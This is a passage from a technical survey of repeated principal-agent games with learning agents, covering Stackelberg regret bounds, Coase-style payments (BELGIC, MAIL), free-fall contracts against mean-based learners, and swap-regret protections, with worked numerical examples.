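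If L is bounded, a small error by the agent can reduce the principal's reward only slightly. The principal can then start learning at once, using a larger UCB bonus to allow for the agent's errors. It needs to know an upper limit on L to set this bonus. Both sides achieve √T regret against the original Stackelberg values, with a factor of L in the principal's bound and L² in the agent's. When L is 4,000, both bounds exceed the number of rounds in a million-round game, so they don't contradict the impossibility result.

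Donahue and colleagues therefore advise avoiding near-ties, for example by letting users express their preferences in finer detail. A recommender system that collects only a thumbs up or down may record the same feedback for two films that a user values very differently.

The other way to reach √T is to lower the benchmark further, so that it also allows for each side's own errors. The principal is then compared with the worst result it could get from any plausible action. In the first pair of games, this lowers its benchmark from about 0.5 to about 0.2, although it could earn 0.5 by always playing B. The faster rate is therefore worth little to the principal in these games. Donahue and colleagues' proof also requires the principal to see the agent's responses and both sides to use specific algorithms.

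### Limiting misalignment

Other research gives the principal stronger guarantees by assuming more about the game or the agent. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) studies uncertainty about a "state of the world" that both sides see at the end of each round. It makes no assumption about how these states arise.

The running example is a drug company that designs a clinical trial for each new drug and a regulator that decides whether to approve it. Suppose both know that a third of all drugs are good. The company's best trial recommends approval for every good drug and half of the bad ones. Exactly half of the recommended drugs are then good, so the regulator does equally well by approving or rejecting them. If it approves them, two thirds of all drugs reach the market. If it believed that even slightly fewer than a third of drugs were good, it would reject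 them all.

When nobody knows the share of good drugs, the company forecasts it from past results. It then picks the trial that works best if the forecast is right and the regulator's response is only approximately optimal. Camara and colleagues compare the company's results with those of the best single trial design, given how the regulator would have responded.

One approach is to assume that the agent has low "counterfactual internal regret", meaning that it makes full use of its information whatever policy the principal chooses. Ordinary regret conditions are too weak, because an agent with inside information can easily meet them and still act erratically in ways that hurt the principal. The principal ignores the agent's past responses when it sets its policy, so the agent gains nothing by trying to manipulate the principal.

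Camara and colleagues also limit misalignment by assuming that an error that lowers the agent's payoff by ε lowers the principal's by at most a fixed multiple of ε. This excludes games like the first pair above, where an error of 0.0001 lowers the principal's payoff by 0.4. Under their assumptions, the principal's regret is sublinear for any sequence of states, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of possible states.

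*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) reduces this growth to a polynomial and, in some settings, removes the limit on misalignment. The principal looks for a stable policy, under which every alternative response is either clearly worse for the agent or almost as good for the principal. For example, the drug company could recommend approval for 45% of the bad drugs instead of half. About 53% of the recommended drugs would then be good, so the regulator would have a clear reason to approve them. The approval rate would fall only from 67% to 63%.

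The same approach works for linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the value it produces. Suppose an agent produces 0.9 on average if it works hard and 0.4 if it doesn't, and hard work costs it 0.2. With a share of 40%, the agent is indifferent, and the principal keeps 0.54 if it works hard and 0.24 if it doesn't. With a share of 42%, the agent gains 0.01 by working hard, and the principal keeps 0.52. Collina and colleagues prove that a small increase in the share can always make the contract stable. The principal's total regret is of order T^(7/8) for linear contracts and T^(9/10) for persuasion problems with two states, such as good and bad drugs.

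These results still depend on two assumptions about the agent. First, it must have low swap regret, which means that it could not have gained much by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. This must hold separately for each policy and recommendation the principal gives it. Second, the agent must have no secret information about the states. An agent that knew the states in advance could keep its swap regret low and still cause the principal linear regret.

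Stable policies that are also close to optimal don't always exist. In game 1 above, action B is stable but earns the principal 0.1 less than A does at its best, and the principal can't choose a slightly adjusted version of A instead.

### Agents that learn about the principal

In the remaining models, the agent knows its own payoffs but has to predict what the principal will do. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) assumes that the agent forecasts the principal's strategy and plays its best response to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, which means that across all rounds with the same forecast, the principal's actual strategies must average out to that forecast.

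In the long run, the principal's average payoff can then reach its Stackelberg value but not exceed it. Across all the rounds in which the agent makes the same forecast, the principal on average plays the forecast strategy, and the agent plays its best response to that strategy. The principal therefore earns what it would have earned by openly committing to the strategy, which is at most the Stackelberg value.

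To reach that value, the principal has to learn how the agent responds to different strategies, keeping to each one long enough for the agent's forecasts to catch up. How long this takes depends on how quickly the agent adapts, which is hard to infer from calibration over the whole game. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore design forecasts that are calibrated over every stretch of rounds, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the stretch's length. These forecasts let the principal learn faster, and a version of them also guarantees the agent low swap regret.

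This doesn't contradict Donahue and colleagues' impossibility result. Haghtalab and colleagues' agent doesn't have to learn its own payoffs from noisy rewards, and their result concerns only the principal's payoff. Their game also stays fixed as the number of rounds grows, so the differences between the agent's options don't shrink.

Many common learning rules adapt much more slowly. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) studies mean-based agents, which respond to the principal's average play so far. If the principal has played A for 1,000 rounds, it has to play B for another 1,000 to see how the agent responds to an even mixture of the two. Testing a mixture with 90% A then takes 8,000 more rounds of A. Jumping between very different strategies soon becomes impractical, and the paper cites a proof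 that the number of rounds needed even to approximate the Stackelberg value can grow exponentially with the number of the agent's actions.

They therefore settle for a local Stackelberg equilibrium, a strategy for the principal that small changes can't improve much. No change of size δ or less may raise the principal's payoff by more than ε × δ. The principal can search for such a strategy in small steps, which barely shift the average that the agent responds to.

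The main difficulty is that the principal's payoff can jump where the agent switches responses. The algorithm first improves the principal's strategy within a region where the agent's response stays the same. At the best point in that region, it searches for neighbouring regions and moves to one if that gives the principal a higher payoff. Some of these regions can be so thin that random trials would almost never hit them. The algorithm finds them one at a time, each time narrowing its search to the boundary shared by the regions it has already found.

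Under assumptions that exclude specially constructed games, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of agent actions. It still grows exponentially with 1/ε, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove is unavoidable.

A local equilibrium can be much worse for the principal than the global one. If the principal's payoff peaks at 0.5 for one mixture and at 0.7 for a very different one, the search may stop at 0.5. But in security games, where a defender spreads its resources over several targets and an attacker picks one to strike, every local equilibrium gives the defender its full Stackelberg value.

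## Can payments lead two self-interested learners to the best joint outcome?

Two learners may be unable to reach their equilibrium results without payments, as Donahue and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 shows. With payments, an action that helps one side and hurts the other can still suit both if the winner compensates the loser. The two sides then do best by maximising their combined reward and dividing it. But each still looks after only itself, and neither knows at the start which actions maximise the total.

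### The Coase theorem

Economists traditionally thought the state should deal with pollution, which it could do by taxing polluters to make them take the damage into account. Ronald Coase argued that the parties could often solve the problem by bargaining. According to the Coase theorem, if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the outcome with the greatest total value, whoever holds the rights at the start. Lü (2025) points out in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* that Coase's own text does not state the theorem exactly.

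The standard example has an upstream firm that pollutes a river and a downstream firm that suffers from it. Suppose the upstream firm sells each unit for 10, making q units costs it q²/2, and each unit does 4 of damage downstream. Left alone, the upstream firm makes 10 units, earning a profit of 50 and causing damage of 40. The best output for the two firms together is 6 units, which gives a profit of 42 and damage of 24.

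If the upstream firm has the right to pollute, the downstream firm can pay it 8 to cut its output to 6. The payment just covers the upstream firm's lost profit, and the cut saves the downstream firm 16 in damage. If the downstream firm has a right to clean water, the upstream firm has to buy permission to produce. It pays 24 for 6 units and stops there, because a seventh would add 3.5 to its profit and 4 to the damage. Output is 6 in both cases, but the upstream firm ends up with 50 in the first and 18 in the second.

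This bargaining requires both firms to know all the profits and damages. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* cites a study of Danish waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less. The study found that the theorem failed there, partly because the parties lacked information and acted strategically. The paper itself examines whether the theorem still holds when both parties have to learn what their actions are worth.

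### What happens without payments

In the learning version, the upstream firm is the agent. It chooses one of K arms in each round, and its average reward depends only on that arm. The downstream firm is the principal. It chooses its own action, and its reward depends on both choices. It sees which arm the agent plays but not what the agent earns.

If the principal always plays its own best action, arm 1 from the earlier three-arm example gives the agent 0.6 and the principal 0.1, while arm 2 gives each of them 0.5. The best joint outcome is arm 2, with a total of 1.0 compared with 0.7 for arm 1.

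An agent that learns well plays arm 1 almost all the time. Each play of arm 2 costs it 0.1, so if its regret over a million rounds is 2,000, it has played arm 2 at most 20,000 times. In the other 980,000 rounds the pair falls 0.3 short of its best joint reward, which adds up to a welfare regret of at least 294,000. Theorem 4, in the paper's appendix, generalises this calculation:

welfare regret ≥ D × (T − agent's regret / d).

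Here D is the joint loss when the agent plays its favourite arm, and d is the agent's own loss from playing its second-best arm. By the paper's Theorem 2, welfare regret grows in proportion to T if the agent has a single favourite arm, D is above zero and the agent's regret is sublinear. The principal can't prevent this by learning well, because even its best response to arm 1 leaves the pair at 0.7. The guaranteed loss is larger when the agent learns better, and if the agent had no regret at all, the pair would lose the full 300,000.

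### How selfish learning can serve both sides

Now let the principal pay the agent for playing a chosen arm, with refused offers costing nothing. The principal's benchmark is again the oracle's result, which equals the best joint reward minus the agent's highest average reward, or 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The agent's benchmark in each round is the best result open to it under the current offer. For each round,

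agent's regret = best result open to the agent − (μ + payment),

principal's regret = (best joint reward − highest μ) − (θ − payment).

The payment leaves one side and reaches the other, so it cancels when we add the two lines:

sum of regrets = [best joint reward − (μ + θ)] + [best result open to the agent − highest μ].

The first bracket is the welfare regret for that round. The second is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the offer and play its favourite arm. Total welfare regret is therefore at most the sum of the two players' regrets (Lemma 1 of the paper). If each side's regret is sublinear, so is the welfare regret, even though neither side is trying to help the other.

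Suppose the principal offers 0.15 for arm 2. If the agent accepts, the principal has a regret of 0.05 because it paid too much, but the pair loses nothing because the excess goes to the agent. If the agent refuses, its own regret is 0.05, the principal's is 0.3, and the pair loses 0.3.

### BELGIC, a bargaining strategy for the principal

Lemma 1 is useful only if the principal can achieve sublinear regret against an agent that is still learning. The paper's algorithm for this, BELGIC (Bandits and Externalities for a Learning Game with Incentivized Coase), works with any agent that satisfies an assumption labelled H2. H2 requires that, over any t rounds in which the payment offered for each arm stays fixed, the agent's regret is at most C × t^κ with probability at least 1 − 1/t^ζ. C and ζ are positive constants, and κ lies between 0 and 1, with smaller values for faster learners. A version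 of UCB that adds the payment to each arm's score satisfies H2 with κ = 1/2.

H2 is stricter than an ordinary no-regret guarantee because it covers every stretch of the game. The agent can't use an early lead to make up for choosing badly over thousands of later rounds.

The principal searches for the price of each arm by halving a range, as it would with a fully informed agent, but it repeats each offer for a batch of T^α rounds and counts the refusals. If the offer is too high by at least 1/T^β, the agent loses at least that much with each refusal, so H2 limits the number of refusals. If the offer is too low by that amount, H2 limits the number of acceptances in the same way. The principal therefore searches higher after many refusals and lower after few. A count in between can occur only if the offer is within 1/T^β of the true price, so the principal can stop there. The batches are long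 enough to separate these cases if β is smaller than α(1 − κ) and T is large.

The next table shows the principal's search for the price of arm 2. The true price is 0.1. The game lasts a million rounds, with C = 1, κ = 1/2, α = 3/4 and β = 1/4. Each batch has 31,623 rounds, and the agent's regret in a batch is at most about 178. The principal allows an error of 0.032 each time it cuts the range. A wrong choice means refusing in the first three batches and accepting in the last.

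| Offer for arm 2 | Agent's loss per wrong choice | Most wrong choices it can make | Range after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.400 | 445 | 0 to 0.532 |
| 0.266 | 0.166 | 1,072 | 0 to 0.297 |
| 0.149 | 0.049 | 3,650 | 0 to 0.180 |
| 0.090 | 0.010 | 18,090 | 0.059 to 0.122 |

With these settings, the principal treats a batch as conclusive if it contains fewer than 5,623 refusals or fewer than 5,623 acceptances. In the last batch, the agent is so close to indifferent that it may, for example, accept 12,000 times and refuse the rest. The principal then knows that the price is between 0.059 and 0.122.

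The principal takes the upper end and adds 1/T^β and a safety margin of C × T^((κ−1)/2), each 0.032 here, which gives an offer of 0.185. Once it has an offer for every arm, the principal runs an ordinary bandit algorithm such as UCB over all combinations of the agent's arm and its own action, counting its reward minus the payment. It leaves out rounds in which the agent refuses, because those rewards come from a different arm.

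The margin determines how fast the principal can learn. With a margin of m, the principal overpays by mT over T rounds. The agent loses at least m each time it refuses, so an agent with regret T^κ can refuse at most T^κ/m times. The sum of these two losses is smallest when m is about T^((κ−1)/2), which makes both of order T^((1+κ)/2). For an agent that runs UCB, this gives T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Lemma 1 gives a bound of the same order on welfare regret.

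### Why payments overcome near-ties

Donahue and colleagues' impossibility result depends on differences too small to detect. Suppose two arms differ by only 0.0001 in value to the agent, in an unknown direction, and the principal earns 0.4 more from one of them. If the noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of 1, the agent would need on the order of 100 million plays to find out which arm it prefers. Until then, the principal must accept whichever arm the agent settles on, unless it can pay the agent to choose the other. Suppose it offers 0.03 for the arm it wants. That arm is now better for the agent by at least 0.0299, a difference the agent can detect after about a thousand plays. The agent also doesn't have to learn the payment from experience, because the principal announces it.

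The principal pays 30,000 over a million rounds and gains up to 400,000. As the game gets longer, the principal can lower the margin, because the agent has more time to detect a small difference. The average cost per round then approaches zero.

The benchmark also matters. In Donahue and colleagues' games, each side wants its own equilibrium result, which a tiny change in the agent's rewards can reduce from 0.6 to almost nothing. The best joint reward can't change so sharply, because changing the agent's rewards by 0.0001 changes the total by at most 0.0001. Payments can divide that total in any proportion.

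### A simulation with ten levels of output

*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* tests BELGIC on two simulated firms. The upstream firm chooses among ten levels of output, each game lasts five million rounds, and the results are averaged over ten runs. The upstream firm's own profit is highest at level 5, but the two firms' joint profit is highest at level 8. The upstream firm therefore produces too little, and the externality is a benefit to the downstream firm rather than pollution. The paper compares a version in which both firms run UCB without payments with one in which the downstream firm uses BELGIC. With BELGIC, the upstream firm's choices move towards the social optimum.

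The paper's profit formulas don't produce these optima. The upstream firm's formula, for example, peaks at an output of 30. The paper also doesn't give the values of C, α and β used in the simulation, but they almost certainly aren't the ones in its guarantee for UCB. With those values, the price search could last 6.3 million rounds, longer than the game, and the safety margin would be 3.7, even though the theory assumes that each arm is worth at most 1 to the agent. The paper plots how often the upstream firm chose each level, not the regret, so the simulation supports the claim that payments shift behaviour but doesn't test the T^(3/4) rate.

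### Can the principal learn faster than the agent?

Since (1 + κ)/2 is always larger than κ, the principal's bound is worse than the agent's. The paper concludes that the principal "never learns faster" than the agent, but an upper bound on regret can't establish this, because it only limits how badly the principal can do. In some games the principal does better than the agent. For example, if every arm gives the principal the same reward, a principal that never pays has no regret, while the agent still has to find the arm that is best for it.

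There is better support for the weaker claim that no principal can guarantee a better regret rate than BELGIC's if all it knows about the agent is κ. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2025), in *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers*, state a lower bound that matches BELGIC's rate. Whatever strategy the principal uses, there is some game and some agent with regret of order T^κ for which the principal's regret is at least of order T^((1+κ)/2).

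The lower bound allows for an agent that makes its mistakes where they hurt the principal most. An ordinary UCB learner is not designed to do that, and a principal that knows more about how its agent learns may do better. Liu and Ratliff's faster rates for greedy agents rely on such knowledge, although they use a benchmark that changes with the agent's estimates.

### Agents that BELGIC can't handle

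Liu and Ratliff object that H2 excludes some of the simplest and most realistic agents. An agent has to explore systematically to keep its regret low in every stretch of the game under any fixed prices, and they doubt that online shoppers do. In their two-arm example, a greedy agent has a one in ten chance of getting permanently stuck on the worse arm. H2 requires the probability of such failures to approach zero as the stretch gets longer. H2 also excludes their exploratory agents, because Liu and Ratliff don't restrict which arms those agents try.

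The objection matters in practice because BELGIC can settle on a wrong price if the agent is greedy. Suppose arm 1 is worth 0.1 to the agent and arm 2 is worth 0.9, and the agent starts with both estimates at zero. The principal always earns 1 from arm 1 and averages 0.1 from arm 2, so arm 1 has the higher joint value, 1.1 compared with 1.0.

The principal looks for the price of arm 1 first. All its offers are above zero and the agent still rates arm 2 at zero, so the agent accepts them all. The principal concludes that arm 1 costs almost nothing. It then makes offers for arm 2, and the agent tries that arm and discovers that it is worth 0.9. From then on, the true price of arm 1 is about 0.8, but the principal keeps offering its old estimate plus a small margin, and the agent refuses every time. Since BELGIC discards rounds with refusals, they never reach the bandit algorithm, which keeps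 recommending arm 1. The pair loses 0.1 a round for the rest of the game.

An agent that satisfies H2 would have tried arm 2 during the first search and then refused the low offers for arm 1. Liu and Ratliff's own algorithm doesn't depend on the agent doing this. It pays the agent to play each arm thousands of times before it relies on any price.

### Who keeps the surplus

In the two-arm example, moving from arm 1 to arm 2 raises the joint reward by 0.3. A principal that knew the exact payment needed to make the agent switch would keep all of this gain. With BELGIC's offer of 0.185, the agent gets 0.085 of the gain and the principal gets 0.215. In longer games, the search becomes more precise and the margin shrinks, so the principal's share approaches the full gain.

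This division depends on H2, an assumption that rules out bluffing as well as poor learning. An agent could bluff by refusing good offers during the search to try to raise its price. But turning down the offer of 0.266 for a whole batch would lose it about 5,200, and H2 allows a loss of only 178.

Property rights also affect the division. If the downstream firm had the right to decide which arm the upstream firm plays, it would choose arm 2, which is worth 0.5 to it. The upstream firm would have to offer 0.4 to get arm 1 instead, and it wouldn't, because arm 1 is worth only 0.1 more to it than arm 2. The firms would again reach the best joint outcome, but with 0.5 each instead of 0.6 for the upstream firm and 0.4 for the downstream one. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* argues in an appendix that the method works equally well with the rights reversed. The upstream firm would then make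 the offers and search for prices.

The principal's interest in a large share also slows progress toward the best joint outcome. If the principal always paid 0.1 more than the minimum the agent needs, an agent with regret √T would refuse only about 10√T times. A rough calculation suggests that, with suitable batch lengths, welfare regret could then fall from order T^(3/4) to about T^(2/3). But the principal would give up 0.1 in every round, and its own regret would grow in proportion to T, so a selfish principal would choose a smaller margin and accept more refusals.

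### Chains of principals and agents

Many agents delegate part of their work. A company may pay a contractor to collect data, and the contractor may pay someone else to run the servers. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues model this as a tree in which each player is the agent of the player above and the principal of the players below. A player's reward depends on its own action and the actions of the players directly below it. It can pay only those players, and it sees their actions but not their rewards.

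Consider an owner, a contractor and a worker. The worker earns 0.5 from an easy job and 0.3 from a hard one, so the contractor must pay the worker 0.2 to do the hard job. The contractor provides either a basic or a premium service. The basic service earns the contractor 0.5 if the worker does the easy job and 0.4 if the worker does the hard one. The premium service earns it 0.1 with the easy job and 0.6 with the hard one. After paying the worker, the contractor makes at most 0.4 from the premium service, compared with 0.5 from the basic one. The owner earns 0.6 if the contractor provides the premium service and 0.2 otherwise.

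The owner only has to offer the contractor 0.1. The contractor then provides the premium service and, in its own interest, pays the worker 0.2 to do the hard job. All three end up with 0.5, and the total of 1.5 is the highest possible. The owner doesn't need to know that the worker exists, because the contractor's price already includes what it has to pay the worker. Scheid and colleagues prove that in any tree, if every player pays the minimum incentives and chooses what is best for itself, the result is the best joint outcome.

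The players learn the prices with an algorithm called MAIL (Multi-Agent Incentivized Learning), which resembles BELGIC. The players at the bottom start learning immediately. Each player above waits until those below respond reliably, then searches for their prices in batches, and finally runs a bandit algorithm on its rewards net of payments. All players' regret and the welfare regret are then sublinear, without a central coordinator. The rate gets much worse with every level. In the table, depth 1 is the bottom of the tree, and the rates omit logarithms. The last column shows what happens if each level meets the worst agent that the lower bound allows.

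| Depth of the player | Regret bound with MAIL | Factor for halving the average loss | Rate if the lower bound applied at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(1/2) | 4 | T^(1/2) |
| 2 | T^(7/8) | 256 | T^(3/4) |
| 3 | T^(17/18) | 262,144 | T^(7/8) |

MAIL's bound at depth d has the exponent 1 − 1/(2d²), while repeating the lower bound gives 1 − 1/2^d. In trees with seven or more levels, MAIL's exponent is smaller at the top. The two results are consistent because players that run MAIL control their mistakes more tightly than the worst-case agents do. Each player overpays slightly, so the players below lose by deviating and errors spread upwards more slowly.

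The guarantee also requires very long games. The paper's simulation has 13 players on three levels, and each player has five actions. For a tree of that size, the game must last nearly 10^33 rounds before the theorem applies. The theorem shows that payments between neighbours are enough in principle to coordinate a whole hierarchy, but it gives no useful estimate of how long this takes.

### When actions change the situation

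In all these games, an arm's average rewards don't depend on what the players did before. That assumption doesn't fit pollution, which builds up. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, extends the approach to games in which the agent's actions also change the state of the world, and therefore what both sides can earn later. The game has T episodes, each with a fixed number of steps.

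The price of an action now depends on the state. It equals the long-run value the agent gives up by taking the action the principal wants instead of its own best action in that state. A factory may demand more to clean up today if a clean river brings it no benefit tomorrow. The principal first uses batches of fixed offers to estimate the price of each action in each state. It then runs a reinforcement learning algorithm on its rewards minus payments to learn what to do in each state.

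Helou's Theorem 1 states that welfare regret is sublinear if three conditions hold: the agent's regret over the whole game is at most of order T^κ, the process visits every state about T^α times in each batch, and the principal's own algorithm has sublinear regret. The condition on visits is demanding because, if a river stays polluted for years, the principal cannot learn during that time which prices apply when it is clean.

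The theorem can't be right as stated, because Helou measures the agent's regret against the policy that would be best for it without payments. An agent that always follows that policy, whatever the principal offers, has no regret, yet the principal can't influence it. The natural correction is to measure regret against the agent's best response to the current payments.

Even then, the short proof in the appendix has gaps. The agent's regret is limited only over the whole game, but the proof assumes a tighter limit within each batch. With κ = 0.5, α = 0.75 and β = 0.3, which the theorem permits, an agent that loses T^(−0.3) per wrong choice could make T^0.8 wrong choices without exceeding the whole-game limit. That is more than the T^0.75 episodes in a batch, so the principal might learn nothing from the batch. The final offers also lack BELGIC's safety margin, so they may leave the agent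 exactly indifferent, in which case the limit on its regret doesn't limit how often it deviates. Adding an assumption like H2 and a margin might repair the proof, but the rate would probably be worse than the theorem's.

Helou's simulation shows that payments can help in such a setting. The agent moves along a line towards a goal and can go fast with heavy pollution, go slowly with less, or take a costly detour that removes some pollution. It learns by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Without payments, it mostly goes fast and pollution accumulates. With a fixed subsidy for the detour, it takes the detour more often, especially early in an episode, so pollution falls and the joint reward rises. Helou set this subsidy in advance to offset the agent's cost, so the simulated principal didn't have to learn any prices.

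## What happens when one side exploits the way the other learns?

A principal that knows how its agent learns can plan its offers around the agent's future mistakes. An agent can also mislead a principal that learns from the agent's choices. In most of the models below, the exploiting side already knows the game and only the other side has to learn.

### Agents that follow their past averages

Mean-based learners, which favour whatever action has done best so far, are especially easy to exploit. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) defines them by the total the agent would have earned, including payments, had it played a given action in every round so far. If one action's total is more than γT behind another's, the agent plays it with probability at most γ, where T is the number of rounds in the game and γ approaches zero as T grows. Several standard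 algorithms fit this definition, including multiplicative weights and EXP3, which choose at random but shift probability towards actions with better records.

A mean-based learner keeps one record per action that combines rewards and payments, and it reacts to a changed offer only once these records have changed, whereas the greedy learning agent reacts immediately. This behavior is plausible when the agent can't easily read the terms it works under. Guruganesh and colleagues give the example of an intern who must learn from experience how much effort the job requires.

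### Paying first and stopping later

In one model, the agent chooses how hard to work on a project and bears the cost. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays the agent a share of the output.

Suppose the agent can work, which produces 1 and costs the agent 0.4, or shirk, which produces and costs nothing. If the principal pays the agent a constant share of 0.4 of the output, or slightly more, the agent works and the principal keeps about 0.6 a round.

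The principal could instead pay 0.8 a round for the first half of the game and nothing after that. Working earns the agent 0.4 in each of the first T/2 rounds, so by halfway its total payoff from working is 0.2T ahead of that from shirking. The lead then falls by 0.4 a round and reaches zero in the last round, so the agent works throughout. The principal earns 0.2 a round in the first half and 1 in the second, an average of 0.6, so it gains nothing by paying early.

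With a third option, the same trick can be profitable. In an example from Guruganesh and colleagues, success is worth 1 to the principal.

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the agent | Lowest share that motivates it | Principal's result at that share | Agent's result at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Full | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

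The best constant share earns the principal 1/3 a round. If the principal instead offers a share slightly above 2/3 for the first half of the game and nothing afterwards, the agent makes full effort in the first half. By half-time, the records for full and moderate effort are both about T/12. Each unpaid round then lowers the record for full effort by 1/2 but the record for moderate effort by only 1/6. The agent therefore switches to moderate effort, whose record stays above zero until the last round.

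The principal earns 1/3 a round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, an average of 5/12. That is 25% more than it would earn from the best constant share. The agent breaks even overall, because its costs in the second half cancel what it earned in the first.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, and they prove that no other schedule of shares does better against a mean-based learner. The agent's choice depends only on the average share it has received so far. Moving a late payment to an earlier round keeps that average higher in between, so the agent may work harder for longer at no extra cost to the principal. The principal can find the best contract by comparing only the thresholds at which the average share could start and end. In the example, the average starts at 2/3 and ends at 1/3, so the payments last for half the game.

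The result covers all projects that either succeed or fail. If there are more than two outcomes and the principal can set a separate payment for each, a more complicated schedule can earn the principal more. In one such case with four actions, the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753 a round, while another schedule earns at least 0.764.

### When the agent gains too

Exploitation doesn't always hurt the agent. If full effort cost slightly more than 1/2 in the example above, the best constant share would be 1/3, which leaves the agent with nothing. The free-fall contract would then raise the principal's payoff from 1/3 to 5/12 without making the agent worse off.

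With four levels of effort, both sides can gain:

| Effort | Average output | Cost to the agent | Lowest share that motivates it | Principal's result at that share | Agent's result at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| High | 8 | 6.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

A principal limited to a constant share picks 0.10, and the agent then puts in little effort and earns nothing. With a free-fall contract, the principal does best to pay a share of 0.90 for the first five sixths of the game and nothing in the last sixth. The agent puts in high effort at first and medium effort at the end. The principal averages 1.17 a round and the agent 0.65.

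The principal has no reason to let the agent's average share fall below 0.75, because the agent would then make only a low effort. Low effort produces 1 per round, which is less than the principal's average of 1.17. The fall therefore stops while the agent is still well ahead.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, in one family of games with n actions, the free-fall contract multiplies the two sides' joint result by a factor of order n and the agent's own result by a factor of order log n. These gains persist when the games' parameters change slightly. In auctions, by contrast, the seller can take a mean-based buyer's entire surplus.

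### When the principal doesn't know when the game will end

The principal can time the switch only if it knows when the game will end. In the example with three levels of effort, the principal has gained nothing if the game ends at T/2. If the game continues after round T without further payments, the agent stops working, and by round 1.25T the principal's average payoff is back to 1/3.

The principal could resume paying a share of 1/3 at round T, which would keep the agent at moderate effort. But the principal would then earn only 1/3 a round, so its total lead over the constant contract would stop growing. Its average lead would fall from 0.083 a round at round T to 0.008 by round 10T.

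Repeating the trick doesn't help either. To raise the agent's average share from 1/3 back to 2/3, the principal would have to hand over the entire output for another T rounds. It could then pay nothing for 2T rounds and earn 1/2 in each, but its average over all 3T rounds would again be 1/3. The first time was cheaper because the agent had no record yet, so offering a high share made the average high immediately.

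Guruganesh and colleagues derive a general limit from this. Suppose the principal knows only that the game will last between T and γT rounds, and wants to beat the best constant contract by some fixed percentage whenever the game ends. For any percentage, this is impossible once γ is large enough, even if the principal randomises. But for any given γ, the principal can still achieve some small lead in every game where a free-fall contract is better than a constant one.

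### How swap regret protects the agent

In the example with three levels of effort, the mean-based agent ends with a total of zero. Never working would also have earned zero, and no other fixed action would have earned more, so the agent has no regret in the ordinary sense. But all of its moderate effort came in the second half, when the principal paid nothing. With no effort in those rounds, it would have been better off by 1/6 per round, or T/12 in total, and swap regret includes this loss.

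If an agent has only two actions, replacing one with the other in every round leaves it playing a single fixed action. An agent with low ordinary regret therefore also has low swap regret, which is why the principal gained nothing when the agent could only work or shirk.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, measure how much protection each kind of regret gives. Their model covers payments, Stackelberg games and persuasion. The principal knows the game, and the agent must have no private information. Reg(T) is the agent's regret over the game and SReg(T) its swap regret. Leaving out constants, they show that:

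- against any no-regret agent, the principal can secure an average of at least its Stackelberg value − √(Reg(T)/T);
- against an agent with low swap regret, the principal can average at most its Stackelberg value + SReg(T)/T.

If both kinds of regret are 1,000 over a million rounds, the principal can earn about 0.03 less per round than its Stackelberg value, but only about 0.001 more.

The principal secures the lower bound by using the same strategy in every round. The agent then loses at most δ = Reg(T)/T per round on average, but it may concentrate this loss in a few rounds. For example, it could make errors of size √δ in a fraction √δ of the rounds, and each error could greatly reduce the principal's payoff. With the best safety margin, the principal loses about √δ per round, and Lin and Chen show that no strategy can guarantee a better rate.

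Over the whole game, this loss is of order √(T × Reg(T)). If the agent's regret is T^κ, the loss is of order T^((1+κ)/2), the same rate as BELGIC's. The principal in BELGIC has to learn the prices, while the principal in Lin and Chen's setting already knows the game, so not knowing the prices doesn't worsen the rate.

The argument for the upper bound is the same as for agents with calibrated forecasts, except that it groups the rounds by the action the agent played. Low swap regret means that each action was nearly the agent's best response to the principal's average offer over the rounds in which the agent played that action. The bound holds even if the principal knows the agent's algorithm and keeps changing its offers.

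In the three-arm example from the first section, the principal can earn more than 0.4 only if the agent accepts less than its minimum incentive. The agent gives up whatever the principal gains above 0.4, so the principal can gain only a little if the agent's regret is small.

Mean-based learners don't have this protection. In Lin and Chen's example, the principal is a sender that knows whether the state is A or B, which are equally likely. It sends one of two signals, and the agent, a receiver, then chooses L, M or R. The table gives the sender's payoff first.

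| State | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, slightly above 0 | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

In a single round with a fully rational receiver, the sender can't earn more than 0 on average. The receiver chooses R only if A is at least as likely as B, and R is then worth at most 0 to the sender.

Over many rounds, the sender can do better by using signal 1 for A and signal 2 for B in the first half, then swapping them. In the first half, the receiver learns to play L after signal 1 and M after signal 2, and the sender earns nothing. After the swap, L's tiny lead after signal 1 soon disappears. M is now the best response to signal 1, but it did so badly after that signal in the first half that the receiver plays R until close to the end, and the sender earns 2 each time. After signal 2, the receiver keeps playing M because it did well there in the first half, which doesn't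 reduce the sender's payoff. The sender averages about 1/2 a round over the whole game.

(Lin and Chen's printed table gives the sender −2 for M in state A, which would cancel the gain. Their calculation uses 0, as here.)

### When the agent bluffs

If an agent consistently acts as if its rewards were different, as in the earlier bluffing examples, the slack estimator of Dogan and colleagues converges to the wrong values.

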